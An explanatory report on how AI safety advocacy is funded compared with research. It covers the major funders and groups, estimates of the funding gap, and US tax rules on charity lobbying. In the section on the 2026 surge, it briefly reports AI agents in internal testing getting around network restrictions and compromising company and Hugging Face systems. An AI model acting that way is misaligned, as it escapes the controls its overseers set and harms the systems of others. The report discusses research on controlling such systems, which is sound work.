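# Funding Independent AI Safety Advocacy: How Paying for a Movement Differs from Paying for Research, and What Can Go Wrong

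## What is AI safety advocacy, and who pays for it?

AI safety advocacy is work that aims to change what the public, companies or officials do about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most advocates fear that companies will build systems more capable than any human before anybody knows how to control them, and that this could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Their demands range from disclosure laws, which would make companies publish how they build and test their models, to a moratorium or pause, which would halt development of the most advanced systems, usually until someone can show that they are safe. A single campaign may include both kinds of demand. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), a petition to the institutions of the European Union, calls for transparency and legal liability as well as a temporary pause until there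 is a draft global treaty.

Some campaigners who ask for a pause do not see it as their ultimate goal. PauseAI Global, a federation of campaign groups, organises around a pause based on a binding treaty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, its representatives da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument and say they would support a better one if they found it. They lead with the pause because volunteers cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". PauseAI US, a separate organisation, also asks for a treaty, but expects to have most of its effect by making milder safety measures look politically possible.

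### Five kinds of work

Donors worried about advanced AI can pay for research, public communication, organising, lobbying or election work. Research receives the larger share of the money and is not itself advocacy, though advocates use it constantly. A typical example is a graph by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, counts that graph among the most influential work that philanthropy has funded in the field.

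Public communication puts a message in front of people who did not ask for it. The campaign group ControlAI hired a blimp to fly over the 2023 AI Safety Summit, a stunt that Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes as typical of the group's slick advertising.

Organising, or movement-building, means recruiting, training and coordinating people to act together, mostly as volunteers. In Germany, according to da Rui and Fournes, a full-time volunteer plans a new local group's first event with residents, travels to their city and helps them hand out flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter keeps it going if its leader has to leave. Organising is slower and less visible than advertising, which reaches an audience once, but a local group can turn out again next month, write to a legislator or recruit its own members.

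Lobbying targets lawmakers. US tax law distinguishes direct lobbying, which means expressing a view on specific legislation to legislators or their staff, from grassroots lobbying, which means expressing such a view to the public and urging them to contact legislators. Campaigners use these terms more loosely. PauseAI US, for example, counts training volunteers to visit their representatives in person as "grassroots lobbying." It reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails.

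Election work supports or opposes candidates. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers, tech workers and other individual donors backed both Democrats and Republicans who favoured stronger safeguards, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026). Their opponents included Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. By mid-October it had reported a quarter with no new donations, and Hashim and Irwin judged in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that the pro-safety committees had become the major funding force.

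These activities overlap. A protest march is public communication, but da Rui and Fournes value it mainly because it lets politicians see how large a constituency is, so it is also a product of organising.

In the United States the legal form of a group settles which of these things it may do:

- A 501(c)(3) is a charity: donors can deduct their gifts from tax, lobbying is limited, and supporting or opposing candidates is forbidden.
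- A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organisation: gifts are not deductible as charity, lobbying is unlimited, and some election work is allowed.
- A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and must disclose its donors.

Some groups pair a 501(c)(3) charity with a 501(c)(4). One is Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026 to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 election. According to *Announcing Humans in Control*, its charity supports public education and the recruitment and training of volunteers.

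### The funders, and how money leaves each

A grant is money that a funder gives for a stated purpose and does not expect back. In regranting, the funder gives a budget to chosen individuals or another organization, and they decide which projects receive it. A project without charitable status can receive money through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts the grant on the project's behalf and is responsible for how it is spent.

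By far the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By 80,000 Hours' count, all donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient alone gave more than $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Its staff look for people to fund, publish requests for proposals, investigate candidates and then put a case to senior colleagues. A shortage of staff, rather than money, often limits how much it gives. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, estimates that a new AI grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, most of which would otherwise go unspent.

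The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and gave roughly $35 million in 2025. Outside recommenders read the applications and advise on who should get money. The blogger thezvi (2025), who served as a recommender, reported in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that they work under heavy time pressure. Tallinn has openly favoured efforts to restrict AI, such as liability laws and off-switches, so the fund is a more natural place for advocates to apply than one built around laboratories.

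The Future of Life Institute both makes grants and campaigns in its own name. PauseAI took the idea for its demand from the institute's March 2023 open letter, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The institute's *Finances* attributes its funding to more than 1,500 donations since 2014. Elon Musk funded its early academic grants programme, and the programmer Vitalik Buterin made a large, unconditional gift in 2021.

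The other institutions are smaller or fund projects indirectly. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes small grants, typically between $5,000 and $200,000, to individuals and new projects. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors, who pay for the grants it recommends. It directed over $60 million this way in 2025. Manifund runs a website where applicants post their proposals publicly and anyone can offer money. It also gives budgets to regrantors, who choose projects on their own judgement. Advocacy groups have turned to Manifund when short of money. PauseAI UK, for example, said in its proposal that it had about three months of funding left even at its lowest level of spending.

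Individual donors can give without a committee. In *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, one donor proposed that four to six people each commit about $100,000 over 2024, talk once a month, and give separately instead of pooling the money. Small gifts matter most in politics. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* notes that billionaires cannot cover everything there, because some partisan organisations and candidates cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money.

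The pool of individual donors may soon grow enormously. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37–100 billion a year across all causes once the two companies go public. Even a small fraction of that would far exceed present advocacy budgets. Leicht, in *The Flood*, doubts that the field is ready, because Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations and funding that is too narrow and too visible invites a backlash.

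### The groups that receive it

PauseAI Global grew from a chat server that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023 into a federation with chapters in more than fifteen countries. It spent less than $600,000 in total over three years, while Coefficient gave more than 600 times as much in 2025 alone. PauseAI is also a very small funder itself, and lists microgrants, volunteer stipends and support for local chapters among the uses of its donations.

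PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3) run separately from the global group by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, and it takes its own approach. The two organisations currently share a name and a demand but little else. Astral Codex Ten, which takes the global group's side, wrote in September 2026 that they had "recently split acrimoniously".

ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, tries to persuade legislators directly and does not hold demonstrations. Its best-known result is a statement on extinction risk signed by members of both houses of the UK Parliament. Encode began in 2020 as a youth group opposed to the use of algorithms in Californian bail decisions and now campaigns for state and federal AI laws. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the 501(c)(4) sister organization of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research charity, lobbies Congress. Encode and the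 Action Fund both sponsored SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Stop AI and Pull the Plug accept tactics that PauseAI rejects. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI did not allow. They founded Stop AI in 2024, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up the British group Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. It wants citizens' assemblies, juries of ordinary people whose decisions on AI would bind the government. In *About Us*, the group says it is neither against technology nor "anti-AI".

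### What "independent" can mean

When advocates call themselves independent, they usually mean independent of the AI companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, as saying that the lesson of the climate campaigns was "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative". Advocacy groups can refuse donations from the companies more easily than they can avoid money earned in the industry. Pull the Plug's organisers say that an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry backs the group. If Ransohoff's estimate is roughly right, a good deal of future advocacy money will come from people who earned it at the companies the advocates want to restrain.

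Staying independent of government has been less of a problem so far because the funders above are all private. It would matter a great deal to a group that had to campaign against a ministry that funded it.

Independence can also mean not relying on any single donor, which few groups manage. Da Rui and Fournes would spend part of a larger budget on a fundraising director so that PauseAI Global is "never again one grant away from closing". PauseAI's French chapter is closer to supporting itself, with more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll. The Future of Life Institute raised little in 2025 and covered the gap from reserves that work like an endowment, so current donors have little influence over it.

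Outlets that comment on the field also depend on its big funders. Coefficient is the main funder of both Transformer and 80,000 Hours, and the Future of Life Institute funds Transformer's publisher. Both outlets disclose this, but it leaves readers with few well-informed accounts of the big funders by people those funders don't pay.

### The surge of 2026

Public attention to AI risk jumped in the second half of 2026. In July, during internal testing at OpenAI, AI agents got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some weeks later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In October, thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reproduced figures from the pollster David Shor showing that the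 importance voters attach to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole year before. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, although 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

The marches grew too, from a very low base. A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest in May 2023. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Pull the Plug's count, reported in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, was 500, including the assembly afterwards. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at PauseAI's rally on 21 November at around 1,000, though Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported only "hundreds". All of these are small for London protests.

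PauseAI's volunteer numbers grew faster. In mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying, or nearly 50 a week. A Guardian report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* put sign-ups at about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident and at 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, about fourteen times the early-summer rate. A few newcomers made large changes to their lives. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who paused a degree to work against extinction risk and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned.

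Signing up does not make someone an active volunteer, however, and even before the surge da Rui and Fournes wrote that people were arriving faster than the federation as a whole could absorb them. The recruits also don't all share the founders' main worry. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's essay, guessed that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances over AI.

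## Why does research get more money than advocacy?

Research gets more money and staff than advocacy by every available count, though the size of the gap depends on how advocacy is defined. The two most detailed figures date from 2025, and both come from people who worked at the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed that year for lack of money. They had a grievance, but they explained how they got their numbers.

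### Counting people and counting money

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the center, used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the people who seemed to work on AI governance in the United States, and sorted them by job title. He classed a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation mostly did. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors and anyone who worked on recruitment or conferences. He counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one, which he usually rounds down to three to one.

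The ratio would have been higher if he had included British institutes whose research Americans use and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. It would have fallen to 3.1 if he had counted his own ten colleagues as advocates, but he left them out because they would soon be out of work. He also allowed for researchers who brief officials themselves. Assuming that they spend a tenth of their time on it and do it half as well as professionals, he still got nearly three to one. The figure seems sound as a description of job titles, but fully checking it requires the underlying list, which he shows only to people who ask and have a good reason.

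The other figure, the well-known estimate that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy, rests on one informed person's guess, loosely checked against public records. A former employee of the center made the estimate in September 2025. Based on public grant lists alone, the share appeared to be under 2%, counting only direct advocacy, which in practice meant grants to 501(c)(4) groups. Because some funders do not publish their political grants, the former employee widened the range to 1–15% and took a best guess of 2.5% from somebody who knew the field's finances. That comes to about $20 million of a guessed total of $800 million a year.

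The two figures are compatible because Green-Lowe counted only people working on governance, about 22% of whom were advocates, while most AI safety money goes to technical work. Some of the other 97% funds training and education rather than research. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave nearly $40 million to MATS, which trains safety researchers, and $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses.

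A broader definition of advocacy would raise its share of funding. Some charities, such as PauseAI US, campaign without being 501(c)(4)s, so a count of 501(c)(4) grants misses them. Green-Lowe, answering a reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, was willing to count as advocacy court cases, boycotts and changes to a company's charter or to a voluntary technical standard. Research funders also call some of their own grants advocacy. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a grant list from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), includes one to Good Ancestors Policy for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy". Such grants are easy to miss. One critic searched the 158 grants that Coefficient listed for 2025 and found only three for policy work, but a reader soon named five more.

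The total for advocacy depends most on whether it includes election money. Neither 2025 estimate did, so counting the pro-safety political committees as advocacy makes the 2026 total much larger than the 2025 total.

But research money has grown too. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. There seems to be no comparable total for advocacy. Even if donors had put $100 million into elections, that would be less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

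### The largest grants

The largest grants on each side are far apart.

| Recipient | Amount | Funder | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million (2026) | Coefficient Giving | Research on aligning AI with human intentions |
| Redwood Research | $36.6 million (2025), then over $70 million for two years (2026) | Coefficient Giving | Research on controlling AI systems that may resist control |
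| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years (2026) | Coefficient Giving | Public data on AI progress |
| FAR.AI | Over $30 million (2025) | Several funders | Technical research and field-building |
| Public First Action | $20 million | Anthropic | Lobbying and public education |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $3 million (2024) | Coefficient Giving | Bipartisan lobbying |

The FAR.AI figure combines commitments from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Redwood's 2025 grant alone was about twelve times the $3 million given to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the largest grant in public records from a philanthropic funder to a lobbying group. Some funders keep such grants private, so larger ones may exist.

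The one advocacy gift in the same range as the research grants came from an AI company, on the condition that the recipient not spend the money on the midterm campaigns. Advocates who want to stay independent of the industry could not have accepted it.

Coefficient Giving's newest programme seems unlikely to narrow the gap much. *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, is an open call for founders of new AI safety organisations who will create "research, technologies, and institutions". It compares what AI lacks to aviation's accident investigators, medicine's trial regulators and finance's independent auditors, and does not mention advocacy. Astral Codex Ten describes the scope as technical safety "or the surrounding infrastructure", with up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* gives a wider range,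 from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The call fits somebody who wants to found an auditing body well, but probably not somebody who wants to recruit volunteers in fifty congressional districts.

Policy projects have had a separate way to apply for funding. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance accepted expressions of interest until January 2026 and offered money for research and training programmes, among other things. Coefficient has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

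### Five explanations

American foundations spend little on advocacy. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *When Philanthropy Meets Advocacy*, their grants for policy and advocacy came to $2.6 billion in 2014, just over 4% of the $60.2 billion they gave in total. The low share in AI safety may therefore not need an explanation specific to AI, though the comparison is loose because the 4% covers all kinds of policy work, while the 2.5% for AI safety mostly covers lobbying groups. Foundations may still be wrong to give advocacy so little. The same article cites a study by Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits, of 15 successful philanthropic initiatives, such as the campaign to end apartheid. Four in five needed changes in government funding, policies or actions.

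**Tax** is the easiest explanation to test, and it cannot explain most of the gap. Barnes, Ossenfort and Mooney, in *Funding 501(c)(4)s*, give the missing tax deduction as one reason why 501(c)(4)s are harder to fund than charities. If that were the main cause, advocacy groups that are charities would find money about as easily as research charities do. They apparently do not, since Gates (2026) reports in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups of both legal forms are very short of money. The individuals who spent tens of millions on the 2026 midterms got no deduction either. Tax probably explains some refusals, such as the decision of the charity adviser Founders Pledge to leave 501(c)(4)s out of its AI recommendations.

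**Fear of backfire** is a more plausible explanation. A failed research project usually wastes only its own budget, whereas a clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. Some funders also worry that a weak group will use up the little time legislators have for the subject. If these fears drive funding decisions, funders would favor quiet, expert advocacy over confrontational campaigns. To some extent they do. Coefficient's $3 million went to a bipartisan group, and Transformer quotes a report by Social Change Lab which found that most AI safety advocacy had been "insider-focused: expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". But quiet advocacy hasn't had much money either, so fear of backfire explains which advocates get funded better than it explains why so few do. The Center for AI Safety Action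 Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, about a tenth of what OpenAI spent.

Green-Lowe blames the gap on grantmakers' backgrounds. He reviewed the careers of grantmakers at five funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and Open Philanthropy. One person clearly had experience of political advocacy, five might have, and ten had a little. He counted the first as a full expert, the next five as half an expert each and the last ten as 15% of an expert each, for a total of five. The same method gave him 19 researchers. He argues that grantmakers with research training find research proposals easier to understand and often already know the applicants.

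If all five doubtful cases counted as full political experts and not as researchers, the ratio would fall to about two to one. If they all counted as researchers and not as political experts, it would rise to nearly nine to one. The census also leaves out the anonymous recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported advocacy more readily than the other funders. A more basic problem is that the cause could run the other way, since a foundation that had decided on good grounds to fund research would naturally hire researchers. A better test would be whether funding changes after the staff do. Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025, Longview advertised for one that June, and Watney has now joined Coefficient. Green-Lowe's argument would be stronger if these funders' advocacy grants grew faster than those of funders that made no such hires, and it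 would fail if the new staff also rejected the same proposals.

There may also be **too few able advocates** to spend the money. Coefficient's staff say roughly this about conservative groups. In late 2024 one of them wrote that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for such work, but that years of searching had turned up only a few proposals good enough to fund. Leicht adds that the few advocacy organisations already in Washington have strong incentives to protect their own position.

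If there were a shortage of talented people, competent groups would have money they could not spend and jobs they could not fill. The evidence for this is mixed. The Center for AI Policy hired people who were wrong for their roles, but thezvi found more high-quality applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 than it could support, though these covered every kind of work. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience who wanted to move into AI safety reported finding only one or two openings in the better part of a year. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that a lack of talent is not the only problem. Funders may also have caused part of the shortage. In 2025, more than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research, but none trained them directly for advocacy.

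The last explanation is that **funders have weighed the two and think research does more good**. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists some respectable results. The funder paid for Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking ability that evaluators now run before companies release new models. It also supported early work at Redwood on keeping control of uncooperative AI systems, which the British government's AI Security Institute has since taken up. According to MATS, 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. Coefficient's staff have also said they were too unsure how large the various risks are, and what would reduce them, to put most of their money behind particular policies.

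That is a reason to hold back from advocacy, but it doesn't compare advocacy with research. Green-Lowe complains that funders have never shown precisely why they rate research above particular advocacy projects. The best evidence for this explanation would be a published estimate of what another million dollars would achieve in research and in advocacy. A shift in grants would also be good evidence, because a funder that preferred research because legislators were not listening ought to have moved some money to advocacy once they began to listen in the autumn of 2026.

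### What Good Ventures is badly placed to fund

Coefficient Giving also gives a reason that does not fit neatly under any of the five. It says that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, is the wrong donor for some good projects. Its example is certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy.

It also says that a conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and a group working in Brussels from European ones. Many of the groups Coefficient supports want no single donor to provide more than half of their budget, so a dollar from somebody else can let Good Ventures give another. Relying on one large funder does much less damage to a research laboratory, because the validity of an experiment does not depend on who paid for it.

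This could produce a large gap even if Coefficient's staff thought highly of advocacy. They say they can typically offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants that Good Ventures makes. The estimate comes from an appeal for new donors and covers every kind of project, so it can't be applied precisely to advocacy. But if it is roughly right, good projects are going unfunded because of who the main donor is, and the current split of money cannot simply reflect what the field's largest funder thinks is best.

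### Can research stand in for political support?

Green-Lowe mainly argues that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to be reckless and that better knowledge will not remove them, so somebody has to change the law. He writes the value of governance work as Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the people promoting them. If P is close to zero, improving Q achieves almost nothing. He lists eleven "orphaned" policies that academics have proposed, some of them years ago, but nobody has drafted in detail or presented to a legislator. He estimates that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, which is hardly enough to read one report.

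80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* draws a similar conclusion from public opinion. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but they do not yet rank it among the issues that matter most to them. Politicians can therefore safely ignore it, and more research is unlikely to change that.

The formula does not determine how to divide the money. If Q and P both grew in proportion to spending, the best split would be half and half. If one responds more strongly to spending, it should get more. A three-to-one split in favour of research is correct if a 1% rise in research spending increases Q by three times the percentage that a 1% rise in advocacy spending increases P. Nobody has measured either effect. Green-Lowe argues that the basic research is finished, so further spending on it improves Q very little. His argument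 depends mostly on this claim, so it is the one to dispute.

There are good reasons to dispute it. Q can be negative, because a movement that backs a bad bill does more harm the more powerful it is. The formula also leaves out technical research, which receives most of the money. A law can require companies to prove that a system is safe before they release it, but it cannot supply a method of proof. Without one, legislators can only ban the system or allow its release without proof.

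The events of autumn 2026 partly support this. After the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, thezvi relayed an account by Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of a meeting in Washington. It was planned with one member of Congress, but about six came, asking "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" The incident and the resignation had brought Soares the attention he said he used to fight for, but the members had no answers to these questions.

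Advocates can fairly reply that somebody had to be in the room to ask. Representative Greg Casar, one of the politicians who reacted, already took the danger seriously because he had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky for the general public. Having a good answer is also not enough to get it into law. Leicht describes the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that two members of the House presented in mid-2026. It would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, so those ideas, at least, now have backers in Congress. In exchange, it would give the industry the federal override of many state AI laws that it has long wanted. How much safety advocates have to concede in such a bargain depends on how many votes they can influence.

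For governance work, Green-Lowe is probably right that an extra dollar did more good in advocacy than in another policy paper, at least in 2025. The argument does not apply to technical research, and because the "under 3%" figure combines the two, it makes the imbalance look more obviously wrong than it is.

### Are grassroots groups still short of money?

Gates argued on 25 November 2026 that grassroots work is arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given how urgent it is. Gates founded Humans in Control, one of the groups that would benefit from more funding, but had by then handed over the running of it to Jon Warnow. Gates says outsiders don't realise that grassroots work is underfunded because they assume somebody else is paying for it. Gates also says that groups that expect to run out of money become cautious and pass up chances they would otherwise take. Gates wants donors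 to act within weeks, because the period in which anyone can still slow AI down may be short and organisations need time to turn money into results.

Most of the groups in Gates's survey wrote their own entries, and nobody independently checked their claims. Nearly every nonprofit wants money, so it proves little that these groups do. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* quotes the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and PauseAI US as "actively looking for funding". One reader asked which groups needed it most and which were any good.

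The budgets are better evidence. Over three years, PauseAI Global spent about a sixtieth of the amount of Redwood's 2025 grant, and it already had more volunteers than it could absorb. Funding a local organiser's salary would clearly be useful there. It is harder to tell whether the group could spend $20 million well, because no funder has yet given a grassroots AI group close to that much.

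## What does the law allow a funder to pay for?

US tax law lets funders pay for most of what a grassroots group does, including protests, advertising, recruitment and pressure on companies. It restricts attempts to influence legislation and elections, and the limits depend on who gives the money. Individuals can pay for as much lobbying as they like from after-tax income. A public charity, which is a 501(c)(3) with broad public support, may do a limited amount of lobbying. A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person, family or company, owes a tax on anything it spends on lobbying, but it can still give to charities that lobby.

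### Why foundations have stricter rules

Until 1969, neither foundations nor other charities could make lobbying a "substantial part" of what they did. The Senate Finance Committee pointed out that year that this limit let a large organisation lobby much more than a small one. The only penalty was the loss of tax exemption, and some foundations ignored the rule because they knew the government would not impose it.

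Several grants by the Ford Foundation helped turn Congress against this arrangement. In 1967 Ford gave $175,000 to the Cleveland branch of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights group, partly to register voters. More than 25,000 people registered, nearly three quarters of them black. That November, according to Philanthropy Daily, Carl Stokes was elected mayor by 1,851 votes, becoming the first black mayor of a major American city. In 1969, less than a week before a House committee opened hearings on tax reform, the New York Times reported that Ford had given $131,000 to eight former aides of Senator Robert Kennedy, who had been assassinated the year before. Ford's press release had promised them up to a year of "leisure and freedom from immediate financial concerns". McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president, told the committee that the grants were educational, but few members believed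 it.

The Tax Reform Act of 1969 followed in December. Fishman (2020), in *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty*, matches the main controversies to the rules they produced:

- The grants to Kennedy's aides led to conditions on foundations' grants to individuals.
- The Cleveland grant led to a rule that foundations may pay for voter registration only through nonpartisan organisations that work in at least five states and in more than one election.
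- A Brooklyn congressman, John Rooney, testified that a rival had used a family foundation's grants to woo voters. Congress then barred foundations from spending money to influence a specific election.
- Ford's support for community-run schools in Ocean Hill-Brownsville, also in Brooklyn, had ended in a teachers' strike. It led to "expenditure responsibility", a duty to supervise grants to organisations that are not public charities.

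The Act also removed the "substantial part" allowance for foundations, so any lobbying expenditure became taxable. The Finance Committee justified this by calling foundations "stewards of public trusts", whose assets no longer had the same status as a private person's money. Fishman adds that most of the Act came from a 1965 Treasury report or older concerns, so Ford's grants do not explain all of it. But the limits on political spending were the most direct result of the hearings, and many black Americans saw them as a backlash against the civil rights movement.

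### How much a charity may lobby

A public charity can choose between two ways of measuring its lobbying. If it does nothing, the old "substantial part" test applies. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) weighs all the circumstances, including the money the charity spends on lobbying and the time its staff and volunteers give to it. The IRS has never said what share is too much. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Under the Insubstantial Part Test* (2021) mentions a 1952 federal court decision that referred to 5% of an organisation's time and effort. According to *Public Charities can Lobby* (2021), most tax practitioners regard 3–5% of a charity's activities as safe. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its exemption and owe a tax of 5% of its lobbying expenditure. Managers who knowingly approved the spending can owe another 5%.

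This test suits a volunteer movement badly. Suppose 500 volunteers each spend a day phoning legislators for a charity with eight full-time staff. Together they do about two years of one person's work, or a fifth of all the work done for the charity that year if it has no other volunteers.

In 1976 Congress created an alternative, the expenditure test in section 501(h) of the tax code, which counts only the money a charity spends. A charity chooses it by filing a short form. In one of the official examples, a charity trains unpaid volunteers to go door to door collecting signatures for a bill. The charity must count what it spends on recruiting and training the volunteers and on printing the petitions, but not the volunteers' time. In the phone-call example, the 500 days would not count, but the wages of the staff who organised the calls would.

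The ceiling rises with the charity's size, but more and more slowly, as the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out:

| Yearly spending on charitable purposes | Most the charity may spend on lobbying |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount above $1 million |
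| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount above $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying ($225,000 plus 5% of the remaining $500,000). The tax code lets it spend all of that on professional lobbyists who talk to legislators, but only a quarter, or $62,500, on grassroots lobbying, which means getting the public to talk to legislators. This puts movement groups at a disadvantage, since grassroots lobbying is their main method.

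The penalties are milder than under the older test. If the charity spent $290,000 on direct lobbying in one year, it would owe 25% of the $40,000 above its limit, or $10,000. It would risk its exemption only if it lobbied excessively over four years.

Very large charities may still prefer the vague "substantial part" test, because section 501(h) caps lobbying spending at $1 million a year. For a charity that spends $50 million a year, that is only 2% of its budget. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that some larger organisations stay with the "substantial part" test for such reasons, and Venable's *Lobbying* (2026) confirms that the cap still applies. Few grassroots AI groups are nearly that large. A charity with a budget of $200,000 could spend $40,000 on lobbying under section 501(h), including $10,000 on grassroots lobbying, and would have little to gain from the "substantial part" test.

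### An organiser's week

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* defines which activities count against this allowance. Direct and grassroots lobbying must both express a view on specific legislation, and grassroots lobbying must also encourage people to act. An organisation does this by telling them to contact a legislator, printing a legislator's phone number, supplying a petition or postcard, or naming legislators who are opposed or undecided.

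Suppose that an organiser works for a 501(c)(3) that has chosen the expenditure test, and has a busy week:

| Day | Activity | Legal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Publishes an op-ed in favour of a pause in AI development | Unrestricted |
| Tuesday | Holds a rally outside an AI company's offices | Unrestricted, if nobody urges the crowd to contact legislators about specific legislation |
| Wednesday | Asks the public to phone their senators in support of a named bill | Limited, as grassroots lobbying |
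| Thursday | Urges voters to support a state ballot initiative on AI | Limited, as direct lobbying |
| Friday | Endorses a candidate on the charity's website | Forbidden |

Monday's op-ed could name a bill in Congress, praise it and recommend that Congress pass it, and still not be lobbying. It would become grassroots lobbying if the organiser added "call your senator" or listed the undecided senators.

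It is less clear whether "a pause" counts as specific legislation. A proposal can count before anybody has introduced a bill. For example, a charity is lobbying if it praises one state's law and asks people elsewhere to write to their own legislators in favour of a similar one. But a coupon for readers to send to their legislators saying "I support a drug-free America" is not lobbying, because the phrase does not refer to a particular proposal. A postcard that said "Pause AI" would probably be treated the same way. A demand that Congress ban training runs above a stated amount of computing power looks much more like a specific proposal.

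Under US lobbying rules, a treaty counts as legislation only once the President's representative begins to negotiate it. Until then, a US charity can campaign for an international treaty to pause AI without using any of its lobbying allowance. Spending on a campaign for a congressional resolution in favour of such a treaty would count against the allowance, because resolutions are a form of legislation.

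Thursday's ballot initiative counts as direct lobbying because the voters act as the legislature. This helps a movement because the limit on direct lobbying is higher. The charity with the $2 million budget could spend up to $250,000 asking voters to pass an AI law, but only $62,500 asking the same people to phone their legislators about an identical bill. Spending counts toward the limit from when campaigners first circulate the petition to put the measure on the ballot.

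The organiser could also have spent the week on work these rules don't cover. Government departments and regulators are not legislative bodies, so a campaign to persuade an agency to tighten its rules on AI is not lobbying. A campaign to make a company change its policy is not lobbying either.

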